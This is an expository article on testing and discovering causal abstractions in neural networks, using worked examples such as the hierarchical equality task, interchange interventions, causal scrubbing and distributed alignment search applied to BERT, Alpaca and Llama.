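# Testing posited causal models and discovering high-level variables in neural networks

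## Causal models of neural networks at two levels

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a trained neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. The explanation is often a small algorithm. For example, a network that adds three numbers might add the first two, store the third, and then add it to the sum. Correct answers are not enough to show that the network works this way, because other algorithms give the same answers. Researchers therefore test the explanation by pairing each intermediate step with a part of the network, changing the values in that part, and checking whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm.

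Causal abstraction, the theory behind these experiments, treats the network and the algorithm as detailed and coarse descriptions of the same process, and defines when the coarse description is true of the detailed one. Researchers have mostly based the algorithm they test on their own understanding of the task, but they increasingly try to derive some or all of it from the network.

### Causal models and interventions

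A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule, called its mechanism, that computes its value from the values of other variables. Input variables depend on nothing else in the model, and the user sets their values. If no variable depends on itself, even indirectly, the inputs determine every other value, and we can compute those values in turn by working forward from the inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write Run(M) for the complete list of values that results from running a model M.

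Much of the literature uses an example from psychology called the hierarchical equality task, which David Premack introduced in 1983 to study abstract thought in animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and should answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. For example, the answer for two triangles and two squares is yes. The answer is also yes for a triangle with a square next to a square with a pentagon, since neither pair matches. For two triangles next to a square and a pentagon, the answer is no. Humans and chimpanzees can do this task, while pigeons have not shown that they can.

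An obvious algorithm solves the task. Call the four objects A1 to A4, and let square brackets stand for True when the statement inside them holds and False when it does not:

B1 = [A1 = A2]

B2 = [A3 = A4]

C = [B1 = B2]

This causal model has four inputs, two intermediate variables and one output. Engineers would draw it as a circuit of three identical gates.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value instead of the one its rule would give. For the input triangle, triangle, square, pentagon, the model computes B1 = True, B2 = False and C = False. If an intervention sets B2 to True, C becomes True, because its rule uses whatever value B2 holds. The third and fourth objects still differ, and B1 does not change. Since B2 no longer depends on its normal causes, the intervention isolates its effect on the rest of the model.

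Some researchers doubted that neural networks could learn such tasks in a general way without built-in symbols for "same" and "different". Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, trained networks without such symbols and tested them on objects absent from the training data. The networks learned equality, and one trained only on single pairs solved the hierarchical task with no further training. This result doesn't show whether the network computes something like B1 and B2 along the way or reaches the answer without such steps.

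### The network as a causal model

A trained network is already a causal model. Each neuron is a variable, and its mechanism is the formula that combines its incoming values with the learned weights. Researchers in the field commonly treat networks this way. For example, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama does sums, represents both the network and the hypothesised algorithm as causal models, with the network as the low-level model and the algorithm as the high-level model.

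Researchers know an unusual amount about the low level of a neural network. They can read every neuron exactly, set it to any value and run the computation again. An epidemiologist, by contrast, has to infer causes from partial data, and many experiments are impossible or unethical. Neural networks are closed and controlled systems, as Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, so the usual difficulties with unobserved causes do not arise. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) similarly contrast neural networks with weather and brains, where the low-level model at best approximates a system that nobody can fully inspect.

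The network's weights and formulas account for every output, but a list of several billion multiplications does not help anyone who wants to know whether the network is robust to certain inputs or treats groups of people fairly, two examples from a Stanford AI Lab post. Even for a small network trained on hierarchical equality, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) report in *Causal Abstraction* that looking at the weights gives no insight into whether the network implements the three-gate model. The difficulty is finding a coarser description that people can use and that is still true of the network.

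### When a coarse model is true of a detailed one

Grouping fine variables into coarse ones can easily go wrong. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) gives a medical example. Researchers once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but trials of diets that raised or lowered it gave contradictory results. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the heart. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount, one through LDL and the other through HDL, and have opposite effects on the patient. Because raising total cholesterol has no single effect, no causal model that includes it as a variable can be right.

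The condition that excludes such cases compares two routes from an intervention on the detailed model to a result in the coarse one. Let L be the low-level model, H the high-level model and i an intervention on L. Two translations connect the levels: τ turns a full list of low-level values into high-level values, and ω turns a low-level intervention into a high-level one. Then H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i under consideration,

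τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

On the left, we intervene on the network, run it, and translate the resulting state into high-level terms. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then apply it to the small model. Both must give the same high-level state. Rubenstein and colleagues stated this condition for models with random variation. The version here is for deterministic models, which suits neural networks.

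Exact transformation is too weak by itself. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) describes two unrelated models that are each an exact transformation of the other. This is possible because the example allows only the empty intervention and a single set of background conditions, so the equation has to hold in only one case. The paper proposes a series of stricter definitions. Work on neural networks has mostly adopted the strictest, constructive abstraction, which requires each high-level variable to correspond to its own separate group of low-level variables. Some low-level variables may correspond to nothing.

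In one of their examples, a detailed model of an election has 99 voters in three groups of 33, and the members of each group respond the same way to two advertisements. A coarse model keeps only each group's vote total and the winner. Setting every vote in a group corresponds to an intervention in the coarse model, because it fixes that group's total. Changing one person's vote does not, because the coarse model has no variable for it.

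For a neural network, the groups are sets of neurons. An alignment pairs each high-level variable with one of these sets and gives a rule for reading the variable's value from the set's activations. The pairing and the rules together determine τ and ω.

Geiger, Harding and Icard constructed a network for the hierarchical equality task that is small enough to check by hand. It has four inputs, X1 to X4, that each take the value 0 or 1, two rows of four hidden neurons, and an output Y. The first two neurons of the first row compute max(0, X1 − X2) and max(0, X2 − X1). Both are 0 if X1 and X2 match, and one of them is 1 if they differ. The other two neurons do the same for X3 and X4. If p is the sum of the first two neurons and q is the sum of the other two, the rest of the network computes |p − q| − 0.99(p + q) and replaces a negative result with 0. The output is therefore 0 when p and q are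 equal and 0.01 when they are not.

In the alignment, B1 corresponds to the first two hidden neurons and B2 to the next two. Each of these variables is True if its two neurons have equal values. C is True if the output is 0. The second hidden row doesn't correspond to any high-level variable.

For the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the first pair matches and the second does not, so p = 0, q = 1, and the output is 0.01, which translates to C = False. Setting both of the neurons for B2 to 0 makes q = 0, so the output falls to 0, which translates to C = True. Because the two neurons are now equal, this intervention translates to setting B2 to True in the three-gate model, which also gives C = True. The two results also agree for every other input and every intervention that the alignment covers.

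Setting only one of the two neurons for B2 is like changing a single vote, and ω does not apply to it. The reading rules also have limits. Suppose someone sets both neurons for B1 to 1. They are equal, so B1 reads as True under the rule as worded, but p is now 2. With q = 1 the network's output is 0, which reads as True, while the three-gate model with B1 = True and B2 = False gives False. No input produces this state, since at most one of the two neurons can be positive. The definition avoids this problem by leaving the reading undefined for values that never occur. In practice experimenters mostly use interchange interventions, which set neurons to values they take on some other input.

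Geiger and colleagues show in *Causal Abstraction* that every alignment breaks down into three kinds of operation. One drops variables, such as those in the second hidden row here. Another merges several variables into one, and the third merges values, so that a range of activations becomes True or False. All three discard detail, so the high-level model can be much simpler than the network. In a fully connected network, every neuron in one layer affects every neuron in the next, but the high-level model may have only a few arrows.

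### Three unknowns

A claim that a network implements an algorithm specifies a high-level model, where that model's variables are in the network, and how to read their values there. A researcher may not know one or more of these, and methods differ in how many the researcher must specify in advance.

We can understand a task fully without knowing which high-level model to choose. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a rival to the three-gate model. It has an intermediate variable D1 = [A1 = A2], just like B1, and a second variable, D2, that computes the final answer directly from all four objects. The output copies D2. Both models give the same output for every input, so ordinary testing can't distinguish them, but interventions can. Flipping B1 in the three-gate model always flips the answer, whereas flipping D1 in the rival never does, because the output does not depend on D1.

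Locating the variables requires a search, and the number of possibilities grows very fast with the number of neurons. In the hand-built network's first hidden row, there are 50 ways to assign B1 and B2 to separate groups of neurons. In a row of 100 neurons, there are more than 10^47. The search is harder still in trained networks, where a variable may be spread over many neurons that also carry other variables. In that case, no division into separate groups will find it.

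The same neurons can support more than one reading. The two neurons that hold B1 also show which of X1 and X2 is larger when they differ, so they could just as well hold a variable with three values. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) notes that the readings of the inputs and the output follow from how people train and use the network. Only the readings of intermediate variables have to be discovered. If the high-level model and the location are already settled, a simple way to do this is to run both models on the same inputs and label each pattern of activations with the value that the high-level variable takes. If two inputs produce the same pattern but require different labels, the proposed alignment is wrong.

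Testing takes the high-level model as given. In the narrowest form, researchers also take the location as given and check only whether the two routes agree. In the somewhat broader procedure that Geiger and colleagues set out in 2021, researchers formulate a causal model, search for an alignment, and then verify it by intervention. The search finds the location, but a person still supplies the causal model, with linguistics and cognitive science as suggested sources. Later methods automate the search but still rely on a person for the causal model. A typical example, *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), tries to diagnose where an abstraction fails. It keeps both the network and the high-level model fixed and trains only the alignment.

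Discovery has to find all three. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, argue that discovery is needed because proposing a candidate requires expertise in the task. People can propose an algorithm for two-digit addition because they know how to add, but nobody can propose one for a network that predicts how proteins fold, where an explanation would teach us the most. Work on causal feature learning already sought coarse causes and effects in detailed data before discovery was applied to neural networks.

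Rubenstein and colleagues and Beckers and Halpern define when one model abstracts another, but they do not say how to find an abstraction. Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledge that they have no criterion for choosing among the exact transformations of a given model. They observe that once any two of the low-level model, the translation and the high-level model are fixed, one can ask what the third must satisfy. Someone testing a posited model has two of these fixed, but someone who starts with only the network has one, and far too many models then satisfy the condition. Every network is an exact transformation of itself, which explains nothing. A model that keeps only the inputs and outputs also qualifies, but it leaves out what happens inside the network. The three-gate model lies between these extremes, and preferring it requires a further standard, such as simplicity or a limit on the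 permitted alignments.

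## How an interchange intervention tests a supplied model

In Geiger and colleagues' three-stage procedure, the researcher starts with a causal model, searches for an alignment between its variables and parts of the network, and then runs interchange interventions, which many papers call activation patching. Each intervention needs two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the network on the source and records the activations in the part aligned with a variable. They then run the network on the base, replace that part's activations with the recorded ones, and let the rest of the computation continue. In the causal model, they set the variable to its value on the source and leave the inputs at their base values. If the part holds the variable, the network and the causal model should give the same output.

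Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. The base input is 1, 3, 5 and the source input is 4, 5, 6. If a neuron stores the sum of the first two numbers, copying its value from the source should change the base output from 9 to 14 (4 + 5 from the source plus 5 from the base).

An older method, probing, trains a small classifier to read a quantity from the activations. A probe can find information that the network never uses. In one network that Geiger and colleagues constructed, three hidden neurons hold i + j, i + j + k and k, and the output copies the second. A probe can read i + j perfectly from the first neuron, but an interchange intervention would show that changing that neuron does not affect the output.

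Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. For a base b, a source s, a high-level variable V and the neurons N that the alignment pairs with V,

IIA = Pr[ network's output on b, with N taken from s = model's output on b, with V taken from s ].

The probability is over the pairs of inputs the researcher draws. The reading rule for the output translates the network's answer into high-level terms before the two models' answers are compared. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA only measures how often the two models agree on ordinary inputs. Using different inputs makes the test harder, so a network can answer every ordinary input correctly and still have an IIA well below 100%.

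### A worked test

The hand-built network of Geiger, Harding and Icard is small enough for us to check every possible swap. We label the four neurons in its first hidden row h1 to h4. The first two compare X1 with X2, and the other two compare X3 with X4. Neuron h3 is 1 only if X3 = 1 and X4 = 0, and h4 is 1 only if X3 = 0 and X4 = 1.

With p = h1 + h2 and q = h3 + h4, the output is again max(0, |p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q), where 0 means True and 0.01 means False. Some copies of the paper are missing the minus signs on the last two weights, but with +0.99 the network would wrongly output False when both pairs differ.

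The hypothesis is that h3 and h4 together store B2, which is True if the third and fourth objects match. In the base input 1, 1, 1, 0, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is False. The intervention replaces the values of h3 and h4 with those from the source input 0, 1, 1, 1, where the second pair matches. Both neurons become 0, so q = 0 and the output falls to 0, which means True. The three-gate model also gives True when B2 takes its value from this source, so the hypothesis passes this test.

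In a rival model, h3 and h4 store X3 itself, and a later step compares it with X4. On ordinary inputs, the rival always gives the same answer as the three-gate model. With the source 1, 1, 0, 1, however, the rival compares X3 = 0 from the source with X4 = 0 from the base. They match, so it gives True. In the network, h3 becomes 0 and h4 becomes 1, so q is still 1 and the answer is still False. This result rules out the rival, which is also wrong about the first source.

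| Source for h3 and h4 (base 1, 1, 1, 0) | h3, h4 | Network | Three-gate model | Rival storing X3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0 | False | False | False |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | True | True | False |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1 | False | False | True |

The 16 possible inputs give 256 pairs of base and source. Over all of them, the three-gate model has an IIA of 100% and the rival has 50%. A score of 50% is no evidence here. Half of the swaps shouldn't change the answer under the three-gate model, so even a neuron with no effect on the output would score 50%.

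The number of tests grows quickly with the number of inputs. *Causal Abstraction* uses a larger version of this network with three possible shapes, which gives 81 inputs. Each intermediate variable then allows 6,561 swaps, and setting both variables from two different sources allows 531,441. A program can still check all of these, but for large trained networks researchers have to test a sample.

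### The 2021 experiment on BERT

Geiger and colleagues first applied the three stages to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They used a dataset of template sentences with many quantifiers and negations, such as "every silly professor sells not every book".

The candidate models came from natural logic, a theory from logic and linguistics for drawing inferences directly from ordinary sentences. Its procedure compares the matching words in two sentences, uses the results to compare the phrases that contain them, and continues up to the whole sentences. The dataset's creators had used this procedure to label the examples, so the researchers already knew an algorithm that solved the task. The procedure has 14 intermediate nodes, and the researchers built a smaller causal model for each one, keeping only that node,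 the inputs and the final answer.

They tested these models on BERT, an early Google language model, after training it on the task. BERT answered 88.5% of the hardest test examples correctly, while an LSTM, an older type of network, answered 46.3% correctly. If BERT did better because it had learned something like natural logic, it should represent the intermediate relations somewhere inside the network.

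Searching everywhere was infeasible, so for each node the researchers tried 11 of BERT's 12 layers, and in each layer only the activation vectors at the relevant words and at two kinds of marker that BERT adds to its input. That made 154 sets of experiments, which averaged 1.15 hours each. At each location, they made swaps between all ordered pairs of 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly, or about a million swaps.

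Because they did not expect a perfect match, they looked for the largest group of examples within which every swap, in both directions, gave the predicted answer. At least one of those swaps had to change the prediction, to exclude groups in which no swap was supposed to have an effect. Requiring only one is a weak condition, so the comparison between networks is more informative than the size of any single group.

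For almost every node, the researchers found a substantial group of examples in BERT and a much smaller one in the LSTM. The best location for the relation between the two object noun phrases was in the fourth layer, at the adjective before the object in the first sentence. Probes could read this relation from nearly every location tested, but only a few of those locations affected the answer in the right way.

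BERT's training data included separate phrases labelled with the relations at the intermediate nodes, and without these phrases its test accuracy fell to 54.5%. The researchers had therefore taught BERT to work out these relations for phrases on their own, and the experiment tested whether BERT also used them in whole sentences. The result does not show that a network would arrive at natural logic without such help.

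### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes another way to test a supplied hypothesis. As before, researchers pair parts of the network with steps in an algorithm. They also treat every unpaired part as irrelevant to the behaviour. They then make only swaps that should leave the behaviour intact, rather than predicting how a swap will change the output.

For each part of the network that the hypothesis pairs with a variable, researchers choose a random input on which that variable has the same value, and use the part's activation from that input. For parts the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, they can use any input. They start at the output and work backwards, making as many replacements as the hypothesis permits, so a single run may combine activations from dozens of inputs. They then measure how much of the network's performance remains.

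On the hand-built network with the base 1, 1, 1, 0, the three-gate model lets us take h3 and h4 from any input whose second pair has two different values, and the answer never changes. The rival that stores X3 lets us take them from any input with X3 = 1. This includes 0, 1, 1, 1, which changes the answer from False, which is correct, to True, so the rival fails this test as well.

The researchers replace activations with values from other inputs, rather than with zero or an average. They consider a component irrelevant if its activations carry no useful information about the current input, but a later layer may still depend on those activations having their usual size and spread. Setting them to zero would disturb that layer and could damage performance even if the component is irrelevant.

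One test used a small network that decides whether a sequence of parentheses balances. The hypothesis had three claims. The first was about which checks three of the network's attention heads perform, and the other two were about where those heads get their information. On a scale where 100% is the original performance and 0% is the result with shuffled labels, testing the first and second claims together recovered 88%, testing the first and third recovered 84%, and testing all three recovered 72%. More specific hypotheses allow more replacements, so they have more chances to fail.

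Scores for different hypotheses are therefore hard to compare. A hypothesis under which every part matters and every input is different permits no replacements, so it keeps 100% of the performance but explains nothing. An incomplete hypothesis can also score too well. Suppose a network has a rule of thumb and a second mechanism that suppresses the rule where it does not apply. If the rule works on every test input, the second mechanism only hurts performance, and a hypothesis that ignores it may appear to explain everything. A few months after publication, one of the authors commented that they were "pretty confused" about how to interpret the numbers. Another commenter reported that hypotheses about small networks trained on modular arithmetic had held up well under the method.

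### What a pass shows

Geiger and colleagues prove that if every swap gives the answer the high-level model predicts, that model is a constructive abstraction of the network. We then know what the swapped part of the network stores and what the network uses it for.

The proof for BERT concerns models with one intermediate variable. Even perfect results for all 14 models would not have shown that BERT implements the whole tree, because the experiments never changed two nodes at once. Testing variables one at a time can miss serious errors. For example, if a network computes its answer five times and takes a majority vote, changing one copy never affects the output, so testing each copy separately could not distinguish between many different accounts of what the copies do.

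IIA also compares only the outputs, so if part of a high-level model doesn't affect its answer, that part could correspond to nothing in the network and the score would not change. Other high-level models may pass the same test, at the same location or elsewhere.

Whether a model passes also depends on the choice of inputs. If we had used only inputs with X4 = 0, the rival that stores X3 would have passed every test on the hand-built network. On those inputs the second pair matches exactly when X3 is 0, so storing X3 and storing the match carry the same information. Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing has the same weakness, since it cannot distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data.

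### Why a failure is ambiguous

A failed test shows that something in the hypothesis or the test was wrong, but not what. The high-level model may be wrong, like the rival that stores X3. But a correct model can also fail the test, and the hand-built network shows three ways this can happen.

A correct model can score poorly if the researcher looks for a variable in the wrong place. The three-gate model is exactly right, but its IIA falls from 100% to 69% if we test B2 at h3 alone and leave out h4. A large network has too many possible alignments to test them all, so researchers at Stanford AI Lab used probes and similar tools to guess which ones to try. If none of the tested locations works, the variable may still be somewhere else.

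The variable may also be spread across the chosen neurons so that swapping whole neurons can't isolate it. For example, a variant of the network could store only the sum u = p + q and the difference v = p − q, which are all the output formula needs. Swapping u, v or both would give an IIA of 50%, the same as swapping a neuron with no effect. But the network still encodes q as (u − v)/2, and swapping that combination while keeping p fixed would give an IIA of 100%. Later methods handle such mixtures by learning which combinations of neurons to swap.

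Finally, the test inputs may differ from those on which the network uses the algorithm. The hand-built network works for inputs of 0 and 1. Given 1, 0, 200, 0, it should answer True because both pairs differ. But p = 1 and q = 200, so the output is 199 − 198.99 = 0.01, which means False. A test with many such inputs would reject a model that is exact on the original task. Trained networks have similar limits, and researchers rarely know what those limits are. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that a variable may exist only on the narrow range of inputs that researchers used to find it.

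These causes can also occur together, and the scores do not show which are present. In the examples above, the right model scored 69% in half of the right place and 50% in the wrong coordinates. The wrong model in the right place also scored 50%. The two scores of 50% alone do not show which hypothesis needed a new model and which needed a new way to read the neurons.

### What people supply and what they learn

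In the BERT experiment, people supplied nearly everything except the results:

- The task, the sentences and the correct answers, as well as the labelled phrases in the training data.
- The 14 intermediate variables, the values that each could take, and the rules connecting them.
- The way to read the network's inputs and outputs as words and answers.
- The layers and word positions where each variable was allowed to be.
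- The decision to swap whole activation vectors, rather than single neurons or combinations of them.
- The 1,000 examples, and the decision to use only those that the network answered correctly.
- The measure of success, which was the size of the largest group of examples without a failed swap.

The best of the permitted locations and the size of the group depended on the network. Causal scrubbing requires similar choices, including how to divide the network into parts. For the parenthesis task, the researchers simplified the network to five computations before testing their first claim. Geiger and colleagues show in *Causal Abstraction* that any graded score also requires a way to compare two states, a distribution over interventions and a way to summarise the results. They argue that these should depend on the purpose. An average may be good enough for research, while a safety question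 may require a perfect match on certain inputs.

A partly successful test can still reveal something researchers didn't build into the model, such as where it applies. In the BERT study, the claim about each node holds only for the group of examples that passed, and researchers can look for what those examples have in common.

The pattern of failures can also help identify a missing neuron. When we tested B2 at h3 alone, 80 of the 256 swaps failed. In every failure, the base or the source had X3 = 0 and X4 = 1. Neuron h4 is active on exactly those inputs, so the failures point to h4 as the missing neuron. We can see this only by looking at the individual swaps, because the average score of 69% doesn't show which inputs failed.

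Researchers can also use a low score to revise the model. Redwood Research did this with induction, in which a language model predicts B after A if A was followed by B earlier in the text. In the usual account, one attention head records which token came before each position, and a later head attends to a position that came right after an earlier occurrence of the current token. This account recovered only 35% of the performance when the researchers tested it on a two-layer network. They then let the later head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, gave it more information about the current position from the first layer, and treated three of the first-layer heads separately. The revised account recovered 86%.

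One of the researchers later described the project's main contribution as negative, because it showed that induction heads are not the simple circuit many people had claimed. The test showed that the first account was incomplete and that the second was better, but the researchers had to think of the changes themselves.

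## Learning where a supplied variable is stored

In the variant of the hand-built network that stores only u = p + q and v = p − q, no swap of whole neurons isolates B2. Distributed alignment search (DAS) handles such cases by learning which combination of neurons to swap. It searches only for where the network stores a variable supplied by the researcher. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that an exact transformation does not identify that location.

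### Distributed alignment search

DAS uses an invertible function, called an alignment map, to re-express a layer's activations in new coordinates before assigning variables to those coordinates. In the original version (Geiger et al., 2023), the map is a rotation. A rotation loses no information and preserves the distances between activations, but it changes the axes, so a quantity that was spread over many neurons can end up on a few coordinates.

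The method works as follows:

1. The researcher chooses a high-level model, one of its variables V, a layer of the network, and the number of dimensions k that V may occupy.
2. For many pairs of base and source inputs, the researcher runs the high-level model on the base with V set to its value on the source. The output becomes the label for that pair.
3. Starting from a random rotation, a program runs the network on both inputs and rotates the two activation vectors.
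4. It replaces the first k coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector, rotates the result back, and runs the rest of the network.
5. It compares the network's output with the label and adjusts the rotation slightly to make the label more probable.

The program repeats the last three steps over many pairs. It never changes the network's weights or the high-level model. Let h_b and h_s be the activation vectors on the base and the source, R the rotation matrix, and K the matrix that keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to zero. After the swap, the network continues from

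h′ = Rᵀ(K R h_s + (I − K) R h_b),

where I is the identity matrix and Rᵀ undoes the rotation. If y is the label, the loss is

Loss(R) = − Σ log Pr[ network outputs y when the layer holds h′ ],

with the sum running over the pairs of inputs. IIA counts each swap as right or wrong, so a tiny change in R usually leaves it the same and gives gradient descent nothing to follow. The loss changes smoothly with R. Researchers therefore train on the loss and report IIA at the end.

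In the variant that stores u and v, the base 1, 1, 1, 0 from the earlier table has u = 1 and v = −1, and the source 0, 1, 1, 1 has u = 1 and v = 1. The three-gate model gave True for this swap, so the label is True. Swapping u changes nothing, so the network still outputs False. If we rotate both vectors by 45°, the new coordinates are (u − v)/√2 and (u + v)/√2, which equal √2q and √2p. The base becomes (√2, 0) and the source (0, √2). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (0, 0), which rotates back to u = v = 0, and the network outputs True. We can find this angle by hand, but in a layer with thousands of dimensions we need gradient descent to find the rotation.

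### Labels from the posited model

Every label in step 2 comes from the high-level model. The rival model that stores X3 gives the label False for the same base and source, so under that model DAS would train the rotation to produce the opposite answer on identical inputs. DAS therefore discovers only the location of a variable that the researcher has already named. A low score can count against that variable, but the search cannot return a different one.

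Geiger and colleagues tested three high-level models on a small trained network that solved the hierarchical equality task perfectly. With one variable for each pair of objects, as in the three-gate model, DAS reached an IIA of 100% in the first layer. A brute-force search over alignments of whole neurons in that layer reached only 60%. With a single variable for the first pair, DAS reached 99% in a wider network. With a variable that stores the first object, DAS never exceeded 55%. These scores were measured on the examples used to train the rotation, so they do not show how well the alignments work on new examples.

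A perfect score doesn't always show what a subspace stores. In a second experiment, the researchers trained BERT to decide whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". Their high-level model had one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the first word entails the second. DAS again found an alignment with an IIA of 100%. The researchers then held the learned subspace fixed and trained a second rotation inside it, using labels from a model that stores the identity of the first word. That rotation reached an IIA of 98%. The subspace aligned with the entailment variable actually stored the identities of the two words, from which later layers could compute the relation.

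The same check on the equality network gave 51%, about chance level, so its subspace seems to hold the abstract relation and not the objects. In both cases the researchers found out what the subspace held by proposing another variable and running DAS again.

### Learning the size of the subspace

DAS leaves the layer and the number of dimensions to the researcher. For an activation vector of length 1,024, a thorough search would mean training a separate rotation for every size from 1 to 1,024. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed this step with a version called Boundless DAS. It gives each variable the rotated coordinates between two movable boundaries, and learns the boundaries together with the rotation. If a variable's boundaries are at c and d, the share of coordinate i that comes from the source is

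m(i) = sigmoid((i − c)/β) × sigmoid((d − i)/β),

where the sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At first the boundaries are soft, so a coordinate can be a mixture of base and source. As training lowers β, m(i) approaches 1 between the boundaries and 0 elsewhere. For the final evaluation, the researchers round the values to make an ordinary swap.

They applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on a task it already performed with 85% accuracy. The prompt gives a price range, such as 1.30 to 8.55 dollars, and an amount, such as 3.50 dollars. Alpaca should output "yes" only if the amount is in the range. The researchers wrote four high-level models that all solve the task.

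| Intermediate variables in the high-level model | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower bound | 90% | about 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper bound | 86% | about 50% |
| The midpoint of the range | 70% | about 60% |
| The range itself | 72% | about 60% |

The results favour the two models that check the bounds, but they don't show which of the two is better, because the second is the first with an added variable and so has to pass tests with more kinds of swap. Each variable needed 5–10% of the dimensions. The checks first appeared clearly in layer 10, at a position shortly after the amount in the prompt, and later layers copied their results to the last position, where Alpaca gives its answer.

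The alignments also worked on inputs that differed from the training data. A rotation trained on the range $5.49 to $8.49 reached an IIA of 95% on the range $2.51 to $5.51. The IIA was 83% when irrelevant text was added before the instruction, or when the prompt asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". This was close to Alpaca's accuracy on those prompts. The rotation is therefore unlikely to have only memorised features of one prompt.

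Boundless DAS still requires a person to list the causal models to test. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they are "limited by the space of causal models we think to test ourselves". If Alpaca used a fifth method that agreed with the boundary checks on most swaps, the experiment would not reveal it.

### Choosing positions from a description

In a language model, a researcher also has to decide which tokens (words or parts of words) to look at. A common choice for facts about a person or place is the last token of the name. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to choose the tokens and the subspace. This network takes as input a description of the variable, such as "the country of a city", and the language model's activations on the base and source texts.

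Suppose the base text is "Vienna is in" and the source text is "I love Paris". HyperDAS scores every pairing of a base token with a source token, and might pair the last token of "Vienna" with "Paris". It then adjusts a shared set of directions to fit the description and swaps the activations along those directions. If HyperDAS has found the right place, the language model completes the base text with "France".

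The researchers tested HyperDAS on RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about cities, Nobel laureates and three other kinds of entity. The score is the average of two success rates, one for changing the chosen attribute and one for leaving the other attributes alone. HyperDAS averaged 84.7% on the language model Llama 3 8B, with a separate version trained for each kind of entity. A form of DAS that always used the last token of the name scored 76.0%.

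Part of this gain may come from the extra freedom. If a token stores a city's country, it should be the right token both for reading the country from the source and for writing a new one into the base. But for city names with three tokens, HyperDAS read from the last token at least 95% of the time and tended to write to the one before it. In late layers it sometimes wrote to punctuation, which was not previously known to store such facts. When HyperDAS had to treat the base and source the same way, its average fell to 76.9%, barely above the older method. Much of the drop came from verbs, and this version still did much better than the older method on cities.

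HyperDAS could also score well during training without finding a variable. It could have learned from the description and the base text whether the answer was supposed to change, then chosen an effective location if it was and none if it wasn't. The researchers prevented this by hiding the attribute in the base text from HyperDAS. They also had to balance a penalty that encourages one-to-one pairings of tokens. When the penalty was too large, HyperDAS blended many activations and still scored about 94% during training, but it failed completely once it had to pair individual tokens.

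HyperDAS replaces a manual search over positions, but the variables still come from outside the network. The benchmark lists the attributes and provides the correct answers, and the researchers write a description of each attribute.

### Comparing subspaces, features and neurons

DAS learns directions for one named variable. Other methods first divide the activations into features without using the variable, then select the features relevant to it. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a separate network that learns to represent each activation vector as a long list of features, most of which are zero on any given input. Such features could help with discovery because they can be learned before anyone proposes a high-level model.

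*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared these approaches on the same tasks. It used labels from the high-level model to learn which neurons, sparse autoencoder features or principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) to swap. DAS used the labels to construct the directions to swap. The baseline was to swap the whole activation vector.

The table gives some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Each cell shows the average IIA over the layers, followed by the best layer in brackets.

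| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | Autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, questions about colours | 77% (91%) | 66% (73%) | 53% (74%) | 58% (65%) | 46% (68%) |
| Position of the right answer, science questions | 74% (84%) | 69% (82%) | 72% (83%) | 55% (67%) | 47% (72%) |
| Continent of a city | 75% (83%) | 68% (80%) | 62% (74%) | 64% (72%) | 53% (62%) |
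| Carried digit in addition | 54% (65%) | 47% (58%) | 37% (56%) | 38% (55%) | 35% (45%) |

DAS was best on all four, and sparse autoencoder features were generally no better than plain neurons. Mueller and colleagues point out that DAS's lead is unsurprising, since only DAS builds its features from the labels. The benchmark measures how closely each method can match a variable that someone has already named, so a set of features could do badly because the network divides the task differently from the researchers.

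How much a high score means depends on the variable. For the final answer to the multiple-choice questions, swapping the whole vector reached 100% in Llama's best layer, without isolating any part of it. The position of the answer is a harder test because the swap has to change the position without also transferring the answer itself.

The carried digit was the clearest failure. The ones digits produce a carry in 17 + 25 but not in 30 + 47, so copying only the carry from the second sum to the first should change the first answer from 42 to 32. The best IIA for this variable was 65% in Llama, and the results for Google's Gemma 2 were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not have such a variable or may store it in a form that no rotation can isolate.

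### Swaps that create their own effect

A learned swap can also change the output correctly without changing the variable that the network normally uses. Suppose one neuron is 1 when a variable is True and −1 when it is False, but no later neuron depends on it. A second neuron affects the output, but it is 0 on every ordinary input. Swapping either neuron alone has no effect on the output. But swapping the component along the diagonal between them, from a source where the variable is True to a base where it is False, changes the pair from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The second neuron is now active, so the output may change. DAS could learn this diagonal if the change matches the label, even though the network normally computes the variable's effect elsewhere.

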